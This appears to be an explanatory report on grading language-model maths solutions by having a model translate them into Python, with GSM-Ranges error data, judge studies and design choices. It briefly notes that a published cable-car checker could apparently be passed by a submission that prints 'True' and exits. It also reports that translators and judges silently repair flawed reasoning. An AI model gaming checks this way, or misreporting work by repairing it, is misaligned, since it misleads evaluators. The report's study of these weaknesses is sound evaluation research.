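# Grading model solutions by having a language model translate them into executable code, and how far such graders can be trusted

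## What a translation grader is and why people use one

A translation grader is a tool for marking worked solutions, usually to mathematics problems. A large language model rewrites the solution as computer code, a computer runs the code, and the output determines the mark. Researchers build such graders mostly to study other language models, which produce worked solutions faster than anyone can read them. For *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) collected 5,000 solutions from each of nine models at each of six ranges of number size, 270,000 in all.

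The model or student whose work the grader marks is the solver. The model that writes the code is the translator.

### What comparing answers leaves out

Machines usually mark mathematics by final-answer matching, which compares the last value in a solution with a reference answer the examiner already knows is correct. This takes little work and is enough for many purposes. A problem that Shrestha and colleagues reprint from GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems, shows where it falls short. Judy teaches 5 dance classes every weekday and 8 on Saturday. Each class has 15 students, and she charges $15 per student. How much does she make in a week? She teaches 25 classes on weekdays and 8 on Saturday, for a total of 33. With 15 students in each class, that makes 495 students, who pay $7,425 in total.

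Here are two wrong solutions, invented for illustration. Solution A finds the 33 classes but miscalculates 33 × 15 as 485, and answers $7,275. Solution B adds 5 and 8 to get 13 classes, multiplies correctly, and answers $2,925.

Final-answer matching correctly marks both solutions wrong, but their errors differ. Correcting the multiplication in A gives the right answer, while B counts the five weekdays as one and so has no multiplication to correct. Shrestha and colleagues call A's fault a non-logical error, meaning a slip in calculating or in copying a number within a plan that would otherwise have reached the right answer. Any other fault, such as a missing step or a wrong operation, is a logical error. A solution with both kinds counts as a logical error, so the non-logical count understates how often a solver miscalculates.

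Separating logical errors from non-logical ones can reverse a ranking of models. Shrestha and colleagues replaced the numbers in 100 GSM8K problems with larger ones, which in the top range were between one and ten million. In that range, Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, got about 24% of answers right, and Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, got about 12%. But Gemma made logical errors in 38.5% of its solutions and Llama in only 19.4%. Nearly all of Llama's other errors were non-logical, and they affected 68.8% of its solutions. Anyone who chose between the two on accuracy alone, for a job where a calculator does the arithmetic, would pick the model that makes more logical errors. A translation grader sorted the errors, so these figures depend on the quality of the translations, though it would take a great many bad ones to produce a gap of 19 points.

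How useful it is to separate logical from non-logical errors depends on the solver. Shrestha and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger model, on 100 problems per range, and it never made more than two non-logical errors in any range. When a solver hardly ever miscalculates, nearly all its wrong answers are logical errors, so sorting them adds little. The method is more useful for small models, and presumably for students.

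Matching can also reject a correct answer because of its form. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of 1 − √2 and −√2 + 1, which are equal but fail an exact text comparison. Matching also passes any solution that reaches the right value, even if its reasoning is wrong. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that final-answer accuracy can mislead in both directions, since a faulty derivation can end in the right answer and a sound one can end in a bad rounding. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' answers were right about 16 percentage points more often than their reasoning, and reports that the gap is smaller for the best and largest models.

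### Translate, run, compare

A translation grader works in three stages. The translator turns the written solution into a program, an interpreter (the software that executes the program) runs it, and the grader compares the output with a known value, here the reference answer. For Judy's two solvers the programs might look like this:

```python
# Solution A
classes = 5 * 5 + 8
students = classes * 15
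print(students * 15)      # prints 7425

# Solution B
classes = 5 + 8
students = classes * 15
print(students * 15)      # prints 2925
```

The first program contains A's plan but none of A's arithmetic. The interpreter redoes the multiplication, gets 495 students, and prints the reference answer, so the grader records a non-logical error. The second program prints the same wrong figure as B. Since the arithmetic is known to be correct, the error must be in the plan, and the grader records a logical error.

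This approach is attractive because it gives each tool the work it does well. Language models are good at reading loosely written prose but less dependable at long calculations, so the model translates the solution into code and an interpreter, which can't read prose, does these calculations exactly. But exact calculation doesn't correct a mistranslation, so the risk of error moves from the arithmetic to the translation.

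A faithful translation is code that does what the solution says, mistakes included. Suppose the translator reads Solution B, recognises that a working week has five weekdays, and writes `5 * 5 + 8`. The program prints 7425, and the grader records B's error as a mere slip. The translator has repaired the solution by replacing its flawed reasoning with correct reasoning. The translator can just as easily make the opposite mistake by copying A's 485 into the program as a fixed number. The output is then 7275, and the grader records a careless multiplication as bad planning. In both cases the program runs without an error message, and the output doesn't reveal the translator's mistake.

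Despite that risk, translation has advantages over leaving the solution as prose, finding each equation in it and recomputing the equations with a calculator. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, tested the calculator method as a way of improving solvers. On GSM8K it raised the accuracy of Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, from 63.1% to 65.4%, whereas having Codex write a program in the first place gave 71.6%. Chen, Ma and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the rigid procedure that picks equations out of the text, which misses many of the calculations that need correcting. They studied solving rather than grading, but a grader that used this method would have the same problem. It would also have to carry each correction forward, because once 485 becomes 495, the next line of Solution A is wrong too. A program does this automatically, because its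 later lines refer to the variable `students` rather than to a typed number.

### How it differs from asking a model to read the solution

An LLM judge is a language model that reads a solution and gives a verdict without running anything. It is easier to set up than a translation grader, and it can grade solutions that can't be expressed as a program. *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2024) divides methods for evaluating reasoning steps into self-assessment by the model, evaluation by a tool such as an interpreter, and validation by an external model. A translation grader combines the last two, because an external model translates the solution into code and a tool then runs it.

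The case for adding the tool rests largely on how judges behave without it. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) started with 720 solutions that had correct final answers. They damaged copies of these solutions with controlled, plain text edits, so they knew what was wrong with each copy. Three judges then marked every version. The table gives the share each judge accepted.

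| Edit to the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Final answer only | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer, and the same value wherever it occurs earlier | 25% | 54% | 62% |

A wrong number in the middle of the working made no measurable difference to any judge. The edit in the last row does strictly more damage to the reasoning than the one in the row above, yet V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted more of those solutions. These two judges' verdicts depended mostly on whether the working agreed with the answer. R1-distill, the smallest of the three, accepted most wrong answers with either edit.

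This result warrants some caution because Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each altered number was used in later steps, so some edits may have been harmless, and because none of the judges was a laboratory's flagship model. A translation grader would not necessarily do better on the same test. In the second row the final answer is still correct, and a grader like Shrestha and colleagues', which translates only the solutions whose answers don't match the reference, would pass all of these solutions without translating them. Catching a wrong number in the middle of a solution with a correct final answer takes a step check, which means running code to test a single intermediate claim.

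Still, an interpreter ought to help most with miscalculations, which judges seem to be worst at catching. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of flawed scientific and logical reasoning, language models tended to do worst on computational errors when looking for the first bad step.

Judges also fill gaps in the solutions they grade. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a solver concludes that something is "controlled" because it is operational and has dispensers, without citing the rule that connects those facts to the conclusion. A formal verifier, a program that checks whether each conclusion follows from the stated premises, rejected the step. The LLM-based evaluators passed it, apparently supplying the missing rule themselves. The judge in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the reference answer but still misjudged eight of nine disputed solutions that never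 stated a final answer in the required box. Each time, it gave credit to a solution that broke off in the middle.

The translator is also a language model, and a model that fills gaps in a solution while judging it will also fill them while translating it into code, which is the same thing as repair. With a translation grader, though, the repair is visible in the code. A judge that quietly corrects Solution B leaves only a verdict and perhaps a plausible paragraph, whereas a translator that makes the same correction writes the line `5 * 5 + 8`, which anyone can compare with the 5 + 8 that the solver wrote.

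### Where the method came from

Language models were first paired with interpreters to solve problems. In November 2022, two groups proposed nearly the same method, in which the model writes a program instead of working out the answer in prose. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) wrote that the model only has to break the problem into runnable steps, and the Python interpreter does the rest. Chen and colleagues supported the idea by calculating that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting fifty in a row right. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) treats these two papers as the starting points of what it calls program-aided reasoning.

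Gao and colleagues also ran a small test that anticipates the later graders by separating logical from non-logical errors by hand. They made a harder version of GSM8K by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits, and accuracy with ordinary prose reasoning fell sharply. To see whether the large numbers had disrupted the model's planning or only its arithmetic, they compared its prose on the easy and hard versions of 25 questions. The prose was nearly identical in 16 of them, so the problem was mostly arithmetic.

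Program-aided reasoning and translation grading both have a language model write code, but for different purposes. A solver should produce a correct program, and few users will mind if it departs from the wording of the problem to do so. A translator working on Solution B has to produce a program that is wrong in exactly the way B is wrong. Davis (2023), in *Mathematics, word problems, common sense, and artificial intelligence*, noticed early that solvers depart from the problem in this way, in two showcase examples from a system that used Codex on university mathematics. One problem asked for a derivative from the definition, but the code called a library function. The other was presumably meant to be solved analytically, but the code ran a simulation. Both counted as successes because the answers were right. If a grader's translator departed from a solution as freely, the resulting program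 would no longer be evidence of whether the solution was correct.

Davis also distinguished writing code from a third use of language models, formalization, in which the model restates a problem in a logical language for an automated prover. Formalization can check arguments that involve no computation, but the translation is harder.

Using generated code to mark answers, rather than to solve problems, began in computing education. In *Code Generation Based Grading*, Smith and Zilles (2023) had GPT-4 write a function from a student's plain-English description of a piece of code, then ran that function against test cases. In *Not All Votes Count!*, Toh, Ghosal and Poria (2024) applied the idea to mathematics by translating each of a model's sampled solutions into Python and discarding any whose program gave a different result from the solution's stated answer. Neither group examined what kind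 of mistake a wrong solution contained. Shrestha and colleagues did so in 2025, so this report uses their definitions of logical and non-logical error.

Later work extends to related problems. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that has a language model translate the steps of an argument into Python code for Z3, a program that tests whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. The check is too strict, because an unstated assumption is enough to make a step fail.

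LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, work backwards from wrong answers alone. Given a person's incorrect answer to a visual puzzle, a language model proposes small edits to a correct program for that puzzle, and the researchers keep any edited program that reproduces the mistake. They could account for about half of the human errors they studied, but typically two different programs reproduced the same error, and sometimes four or more did. A wrong answer alone often doesn't show how the solver reached it. Judy's $2,925 might come from adding 5 and 8 or from some other route to 13 classes, and a translation grader can tell which only because the solver wrote the steps down.

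## Choosing what the program's output is compared with

To reach a verdict, the grader must compare the program's output with something, and the two solutions to Judy's problem show how much that choice matters. Solution A's program prints 7425, which matches the reference answer but not the $7,275 that A gave. Solution B's program prints the answer B gave, which doesn't match the reference. A grader that compares the output with the reference answer therefore approves A's plan and rejects B's, while one that compares it with the solver's own answer does the opposite.

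### Four possible comparisons

Comparing the program's output with the reference answer requires someone to have solved the problem already. The comparison shows whether the plan in the code, carried out with exact arithmetic, reaches the right value, but it can't detect a bad derivation that reaches that value anyway. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often that happens on 75 problems in quantum field theory. Across 39 models, an average of 7.2% of correct final answers did not follow from the derivation given for them. The figure is rough, because a language model classified the responses and agreed with human experts on only 73% of a sample of 60.

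In one of their cases, Llama 4 Maverick worked out a matrix entry as 28h² + 8h, then wrote 8h² + 4h in the matrix without explanation, and got the right determinant. The program prints the right answer if the translator copies the matrix as written, but a wrong one if the translator uses the earlier result for that entry.

Comparing the program's output with the solver's own stated answer doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so it also works on problems nobody has solved. A match shows that the solver's arithmetic agrees with the solver's plan, and a mismatch suggests a slip. The comparison can't detect purely logical errors such as B's. PROVE, a filter by Toh and colleagues for discarding sampled solutions, relies on this comparison.

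A grader that has a reference answer might as well compare the program's output with both the reference and the solution's stated answer, since the second comparison takes almost no extra work. Output that matches neither suggests both kinds of error, or a mistranslation. The second comparison can therefore reveal slips that Shrestha and colleagues' scheme leaves out.

Unit tests suit a solution that gives a general method instead of one number. Suppose the problem asked what Judy earns if she teaches w classes every weekday and s on Saturday. The right formula is 225(5w + s), while B's plan gives 225(w + s). The two agree whenever w is zero, so B would pass any set of tests without weekday classes. If the expected output is right, one failed test shows that the method is wrong, but a pass covers only the inputs tried. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) calls testing "unsound" for this reason,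 meaning that a wrong program can pass every test. Checking an algebraic identity at sampled values has the same limit. The checker in *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) does this, so its verdict "holds" means that the two sides agreed numerically at those values, which does not prove the identity.

A formal specification states what the output must satisfy, in a language that a verification tool can process. Tools such as Dafny and Verus then try to prove that the program meets the specification for every allowed input. If a tool finds no proof, the program may still be correct. *Propose, Solve, Verify* notes that these tools sometimes fail to find a proof for a correct program. A proof also doesn't show that the specification describes the right problem. If someone wrote 225(w + s) into the specification, they would get a proof that B's formula is correct.

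| Output compared with | Needed in advance | A pass establishes | A failure establishes | Errors that stay invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | The correct answer | The plan reaches the right value | The plan does not reach it | Faulty reasoning that ends in the right value |
| Solver's stated answer | Nothing | The arithmetic agrees with the plan | The solver miscalculated or miscopied | Purely logical errors |
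| Unit tests | Inputs with known correct outputs | The method works on those inputs | The method is wrong for at least one input | Errors on untested inputs |
| Formal specification | An exact statement of the requirement | The method meets the statement for every allowed input | The method is wrong, or the tool found no proof | Mistakes in the specification |

Every entry assumes a faithful translation.

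### Checking the proposed answers and checking for missing ones

Suppose a problem asks for every number x with x² = 5x. The solver divides both sides by x and answers x = 5. Dividing by x is legitimate only when x isn't zero, and zero is also a solution. Here are two ways to check the answer, the second with SymPy, a Python library for algebra:

```python
from sympy import symbols, Eq, solveset, S
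x = symbols("x")

print(5**2 == 5*5)                            # prints True
print(solveset(Eq(x**2, 5*x), x, S.Reals))    # prints {0, 5}
```

The first check substitutes 5 into the equation and passes the solution. The second solves the equation and reveals the missing root.

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) distinguishes correctness from completeness. Let P(x) mean that x satisfies the problem, and let C be the set of answers the solver proposed. The solution is correct if P(c) holds for every c in C, and complete if C contains every x for which P(x) holds. The solution C = {5} is correct but incomplete, because it omits a root. Substitution cannot test completeness, because it checks only the answers in C.

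Testing more values may reveal a missing root, but it can't show that none remains. In a run of 20 problems, Yin's sampling check wrongly passed three solutions, each time because the sample didn't include the value that would have exposed the mistake. Solving the equation guarantees that no root is missed, but only if the software can solve it completely. Yin recommends specifying beforehand which equations qualify, for instance polynomial equations up to degree four with real coefficients. For other equations, the grader needs a third verdict, "undecided".

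The call to `solveset` belongs in the comparison, not in the translation. A faithful translation of this solution divides by x and prints 5. If the translator solves the equation instead, the program prints both roots and matches the reference answer, so the grader records a logical error as a slip.

Comparing the output with the reference answer also catches the missing root, provided the reference lists both roots and the grader compares whole sets. The second condition does not always hold. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) says that Math-Verify, a program for comparing mathematical answers, can go wrong on problems with several answers.

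An answer with missing roots is one kind of incomplete answer. The grading instructions in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) give incomplete answers their own label, which also covers a maximum supported only by a bound and an "if and only if" proved in only one direction. In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026) have their system check completeness as a separate claim. In their example, a solver gives 2 and −1 as all the real roots of an equation, and both satisfy it. Checking whether the solver found every solution of x² = 4, an intermediate equation, reveals the missing root.

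### Who supplied the condition

The distinction between correctness and completeness is decades old in program verification, as Yin acknowledges. In an August 2026 proposal, Yin adds a scale of six Verification Autonomy Levels, which classifies a verifier by who or what supplied the condition it checks and by what a pass guarantees.

| Level | Source of the condition | What a pass guarantees | Example |
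|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | The language model itself | Nothing | The solver writes "I checked this" |
| L1 | A fixed rule taken from the problem, or a recalculation | Agreement with the rule or the recalculation | Comparing the output with the solver's own answer |
| L2 | An independent source of truth | Correctness | Comparing with the reference answer, or substituting x = 5 |
| L3 | A system that can decide the property | Completeness for that property | Solving x² = 5x and comparing the sets |
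| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | Completeness across the domain | The memory-safety check in the Rust programming language |
| L5 | A universal verifier | Completeness for any property | None can exist |

Each component of a mixed system gets its own level. Yin doesn't count one language model's output as independent evidence about another's, because the two may make the same mistakes. By that rule, a translation grader's comparison step is at L2 but its translation step is at L0, because nothing independent confirms that the code accurately represents the solution. Any tests or specification that come from a language model are also at L0.

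The scale is one author's proposal, and little evidence supports it. When language models applied the rules without seeing Yin's classifications, they agreed well with one another, with a kappa of 0.77 to 0.84 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). They agreed much less with Yin, at 0.43 to 0.55. No human raters have tried the scale. A level also doesn't indicate an error rate, and an L2 check can be more accurate than an L3 check. A builder can still ask who supplied each condition without adopting the scale.

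In Yin's own mathematics experiment, the language model did better alone than with the verifying system. The system split each problem into parts, solved them, checked the results with SymPy and combined them. It got 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems right in three runs, while the model alone got all 20 right every time. The checker had passed all 42 of its unit tests. Yin attributes most of the variation to how the model split up the problems, which sometimes led the checker to verify the wrong subproblem.

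The baseline scored 20 out of 20, which left no room for improvement, so the experiment can't show that verification is useless on harder problems. But it does show that a system with a good checker can do worse than the model alone. A translation grader can fail in the same way, because a language model also decides what its interpreter receives. Yin suggests that the verifying system is still valuable because it reports errors, but presents this as a hypothesis and doesn't measure how many of the reported errors were false alarms.

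Zou and colleagues got a better result on problems where there were more errors to correct. Their system checks a solution claim by claim, uses tools such as SymPy for exact calculation, and redoes the work from the first claim that fails. Across five difficult datasets and four models, it averaged 63.8% accuracy, compared with 50.3% for the strongest competing method they tested. The two systems differ in many ways, but the simplest explanation for their different results is that Yin's solver made no mistakes to catch.

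### When translating each solution is unnecessary

To check only the final answer, a grader can extract the solver's final expression, parse it into SymPy, subtract the reference answer and test whether the difference simplifies to zero. This recognizes 1 − √2 and −√2 + 1 as equal, which a plain text comparison failed to do. *ASyMOB* (2025), a benchmark of symbolic mathematics, adds a numerical comparison at random values. If the ordinary parser can't read an expression, a language model translates it into SymPy but doesn't judge whether it is right. This is a much smaller job than translating a whole solution, and it leaves the model little reasoning to repair.

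When rule-based comparison makes a mistake, it has nearly always rejected a right answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used programs. Over 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but they accepted only 86% of right answers on average, and 78% on one of the harder datasets. Some rejections come from different units, such as 3 hours and 180 minutes, and others from trivial differences in notation. *TinyV* (2025) lists a case where one answer has +∞ and the other ∞, and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) has one where −4ni fails to match −4in. The problem gets worse as solvers improve, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are harder to compare.

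Since only acceptances are reliable, the usual remedy is to send the rejected answers to an LLM judge. In Huang and colleagues' tests, this added about three percentage points to the share of correct answers accepted, and over 98% of accepted answers were still correct. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) describes a version that takes a majority vote of three judges.

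The judge can account for a large part of a score, and anyone reading the score should ask how much. On Liu and colleagues' physics problems, symbolic comparison accepted 72.0% of the answers from Claude Opus 5.5, and the judge raised the final score to 98.7%. Over a quarter of the accepted answers (20 of 74) therefore depended on a language model's reading. The judge agreed with experts about correctness on 98% of the sample of 60, so the final score is probably close to the truth.

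Another way to avoid translating each solution is to write one checker program per problem and require solvers to submit their answers in a form it can read. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this for 50 olympiad problems that require an explicit object, such as a colouring or a tiling. In one of them, two companies each run 1,056 cable cars among 1,089 mountain stations, and the solver must arrange the cars so that no two stations are connected by both companies. The checker counts the cars, checks that their start and finish points follow the rules, lists every pair of stations that each company connects, and looks for a pair on both lists.

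This moves the language model's work to a stage where people can inspect it once. A model drafts the submission format and the code, human reviewers examine the format, and a model-assisted audit compares the code with the original problem. The checker must then accept an object known to be valid, and a person inspects the checker a final time. Inspection is needed to find out whether the checker is too lenient, because a test on a valid object can only reveal that it is too strict. The published cable-car checker runs the submission as Python code, so a submission that printed "True" and then exited would apparently pass. Reading submissions as plain data would prevent that.

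Zhang and colleagues acknowledge two further limits of per-problem checkers. A good construction fails if it is in the wrong format, and a valid object is not a proof. A working arrangement of cable cars shows that 1,056 cars per company are too few to force an overlap, but the original problem also requires a proof that 1,057 are enough. Zhang and colleagues therefore have an LLM judge grade the written proof separately.

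*AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) goes further and uses one small set of checks for a whole benchmark. A language model writes between one and six Python functions, then revises them against solutions already labelled right or wrong. On AIME, an American high-school competition, the best set scored 80.1 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. The same set scored 74.8 on another solver's answers. Its main function compares the final answer with a "reference answer". A language model fills in that field, and the published prompt gives it the problem and the solver's output but no separate answer key. Unless the problem text contains the answer, the reference is the model's own opinion, so the check is L0 even though the code looks like L2.

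## Writing a translation that keeps the solution's mistakes

A program's output reveals where a solver went wrong only if the program still contains the solver's mistakes. Language models tend to fix mistakes as they write, so anyone building a translation grader has to design the translation step to prevent this. The best-documented attempt is the grader that Shrestha and colleagues built for GSM-Ranges, their set of GSM8K problems with altered, mostly much larger numbers.

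### From wrong answer to verdict

The grader first checks each solution's final answer and passes those that are right. It sends the rest to GPT-4o, which rewrites each one as a Python function. If the function returns the reference answer, the grader records a non-logical error; otherwise, it records a logical error. A function that crashed would also count as a logical error, so a builder should give crashes a separate label.

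The prompt asks GPT-4o for code that follows the solution's reasoning "regardless of whether the logic is correct, inconsistent, or flawed", and forbids fixing the reasoning even where it looks nonsensical. Both instructions guard against the tendency of a model trained mostly on correct mathematics to correct mistakes. *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (2026) found a similar tendency in models that answer questions about images of students' work. When these models misdescribed a faulty solution, they tended to describe what a correct one would have contained, especially if the question presupposed something the student hadn't done.

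Telling a model not to correct mistakes prevents some corrections but not all. The evidence comes from transcription, a simpler task in which the model only copies out a page. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) gave two small models documents with garbled words. An instruction not to correct anything removed roughly 30–50% of the extra errors that the garbling caused, but it also made the models slightly less accurate on clean text. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini transcribe calculus quizzes and noticed that it sometimes corrected the students' mistakes. Explicitly banning corrections reduced them, but they remained in a little under 2% of the samples.

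The next instruction tells GPT-4o to write a function called `solver()` that takes no inputs, defines its own variables and returns one number. A script can then run thousands of these functions unattended.

GPT-4o must also write out each arithmetic operation instead of copying its result. Otherwise it might copy Solution A's 485, and the grader would record a logical error.

GPT-4o is told not to fix the solver's mistakes, except for miscopied numbers. It receives a list of the numbers in the problem, and if the solver has written 133,785 for 1,333,785, for instance, GPT-4o corrects the number and leaves a comment in the code. The exception exists because copying slips are defined as non-logical errors. Such slips are rare. Shrestha and colleagues found nine in 2,700 responses to problems with numbers above 10,000, seven of them in the top range. Someone building a grader for problems with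 only small numbers could drop both the list and the exception and lose very little.

GPT-4o has to describe the solution's logic in words before writing any code. Each word a language model generates depends on the words before it, so once it has written that the solver "adds 5 and 8", it is more likely to write `5 + 8` in the program. Shrestha and colleagues report that this step made the code match the solutions more closely, though they give no figure. A human checker can also compare the description with the code. GPT-4o extracts the solver's stated final answer in the same reply, so a builder can compare the program's output with that answer as well as with the reference.

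Finally, they set the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one. The same solution should therefore almost always get the same verdict if it is graded again. But a consistent grader isn't necessarily faithful to the solution. If the most likely program corrects a mistake in the solution, the grader will make that correction on every run, and rerunning it won't expose the problem.

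### Judy's two solvers, and a repair

Suppose Solution A reads: "She teaches 5 × 5 = 25 classes on weekdays and 8 on Saturday, which makes 33. That is 33 × 15 = 485 students, who pay 485 × 15 = $7,275." Solution B reads: "She teaches 5 classes every weekday and 8 on Saturday, so 5 + 8 = 13 classes. That is 13 × 15 = 195 students, who pay 195 × 15 = $2,925."

Here are faithful translations of both in the form the prompt requires, followed by an unfaithful translation of B.

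```python
# Solution A
def solver():
    weekday_classes = 5 * 5
    classes = weekday_classes + 8
    students = classes * 15
    return students * 15        # returns 7425

# Solution B
def solver():
    classes = 5 + 8
    students = classes * 15
    return students * 15        # returns 2925

# Solution B, repaired
def solver():
    classes = 5 * 5 + 8         # five weekdays, plus Saturday
    students = classes * 15
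    return students * 15        # returns 7425
```

The faithful functions lead to the right verdicts, a non-logical error for A and a logical error for B.

The repaired function differs from the faithful one only by `5 *`, and this gives B the same verdict as A. A teacher relying on this grader would conclude that both students need to practise multiplication, although every calculation in B is right.

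### Why the translator doesn't see the problem

The translator can notice a miscopied number only if it knows what the number should have been. Showing it the whole problem would supply that, but Shrestha and colleagues observed that GPT-4o tended to correct flawed solutions when it had the full text. They therefore gave it only the list of numbers, which for Judy's problem would be 5, 8, 15, 15 and 1. They don't report how often GPT-4o corrected solutions with either input, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

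Withholding the problem from the translator works best against omissions. In one GSM-Ranges problem, Laurel receives 8,852,986 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a baby shower, and 5,309,889 from her mother. A solver doubled the friend's number and added the mother's, but forgot to include the friend's gift itself. The solution doesn't look wrong without the problem, so a translator that hasn't seen the problem has no reason to add the missing term.

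Withholding the problem from the translator works less well when a solution reveals its own mistake. Another solver, counting the tadpoles visible in a pond, wrote that 12,947,038 more of them hide under a rock and therefore added them. That sentence alone shows that the solver should have subtracted. Solution B has the same weakness, since it quotes the words "every weekday" from the problem. Solvers routinely restate the problem, and each restatement gives the translator some of the information the builder withheld.

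The list of numbers can even lead the translator to repair an incomplete solution. One problem gives Jessa's age as 1,840,103 and asks for the combined age of Jessa, Joan and Mary. A solver correctly reduced the sum to 3 × Jessa + 2,301,494 but didn't substitute Jessa's age. Shrestha and colleagues class this as a logical error. But the prompt requires a function that returns a number, and the only unused number on the list is 1,840,103. A translator that substitutes it gets 7,821,803, which is the right answer, so the grader would record a non-logical error. A builder could prevent this by letting the function return "no numerical answer".

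*Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga, 2025) describes a similar grader, developed independently, that makes the opposite choice and shows its translator the question. The translator, Qwen2-Math-72B from Alibaba, needs the question because it has to rewrite the solution using the letters in the question's template. If Judy teaches w classes each weekday and s on Saturday, with n students per class who each pay p dollars, a faithful rewriting of A ends in (5w + s)np and one of B ends in (w + s)np. The grader compares that last expression with the template's, and a match means that the solver only miscalculated.

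The instructions tell the translator to copy the solution strictly, whether or not it is correct. Yang and colleagues checked 300 of its rewritings of wrong solutions by hand. It had properly rewritten 200 of the 207 solutions with only calculation errors, but just 69 of the 93 with reasoning errors. It did worst on the reasoning errors of Mistral 7B, the weakest solver, with 16 of 27 rewritten properly.

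We would expect this pattern if seeing the question leads the translator to fix mistakes. It isn't proof, because the failures included any inexact rewriting, such as a letter assigned to the wrong quantity, and muddled reasoning is harder to copy for reasons unrelated to repair. GPT-4o, working without the problem, led to the right label in 197 of 200 hand-checked cases, but it is a different model doing a different task. A conclusive test would run one translator on the same faulty solutions with and without the problem. No one appears to have published this experiment, though it would take few resources.

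A translator that isn't shown the problem can't use it to work out what an unclear solution means. Yu and colleagues show the problem to their transcriber for this reason. On 171 difficult handwritten solutions, GPT-4.1 mini with that context produced a usable transcription 84% of the time, against 55% for Mathpix, a conventional transcription tool. Typed solutions need less deciphering, but they still skip steps. Suppose a solver gets 20 instead of 25 and writes only "20 weekday classes". Without the problem, the translator can't recognize 20 as a miscalculated 5 × 5. It can only enter 20 in the code, so the grader records a logical error for what was probably an arithmetic slip.

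The translator also can't check whether its code makes sense as an answer to the question. It can't tell whether a variable called `total` holds the classes in a day or in a week, and if it misreads an ambiguous sentence, nothing in its instructions will reveal the mistake. One remedy is to have the translator write the code without seeing the problem, then have a second reader, who can see everything but can't change the code, look for places where the code and the solution disagree.

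### What the grader found

To build GSM-Ranges, Shrestha and colleagues took the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K and removed those whose answers involve division or fractions, because new numbers could produce nonsense such as half a person. They chose 100 of the remaining questions at random and turned each into a template that produces problems at six levels. At the first level, each number has as many digits as the original. At the second, numbers range from 100 to 1,000, and the range grows tenfold with each level until it reaches 1 million to 10 million. Where a problem multiplies two quantities, the templates enlarge only one of them. In the top-level version of Judy's problem, she teaches 3,124,213 classes every weekday and 7,832,129 on Saturday, but each class still has 25 students, who pay $35 each.

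Each level has 5,000 problems, with 50 variants per question. The same plan solves a question at every level, so a solver that planned reliably would make logical errors at the same rate at every level. The table gives the share of all solutions with each kind of error at the lowest and highest levels.

| Solver | Logical, original digits | Logical, 1–10 million | Non-logical, original digits | Non-logical, 1–10 million |
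|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3% | 38.5% | 3.6% | 37.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 33.3% | 43.3% | 9.3% | 42.0% |
| WizardMath 7B v1.1 | 8.1% | 19.1% | 4.1% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.5% | 19.4% | 1.9% | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.5% | 17.3% | 0.5% | 38.6% |
| Mathstral 7B v0.1 | 9.0% | 14.8% | 2.0% | 27.6% |
| Phi 3 Mini 4K | 7.7% | 12.2% | 0.5% | 28.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 16.4% |
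| GPT-4o | 5.1% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 5.2% |

Miscalculation rose steeply, as expected. More surprisingly, logical errors also rose for every solver except GPT-4o, which was also the translator and so graded its own work. Most of this rise came early. Gemma's logical error rate rose from 24.3% to 32.3% by the third level, then by only about six more points over the next three. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on few large numbers, so all numbers beyond some size are about equally unfamiliar to them. About 95% of the numbers in GSM8K are below 1,000, which fits this explanation, but the researchers couldn't inspect the models' training data.

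An independent study by Yang and colleagues supports the finding. Across six solvers and 250 other GSM8K questions, reasoning errors averaged 9.9% on the original questions, 14.1% with new numbers up to 99, and 19.2% with numbers up to 9,999. Mistakes by the translators could account for some of the smaller rises in either study, but are much less likely to account for Gemma's 14-point rise.

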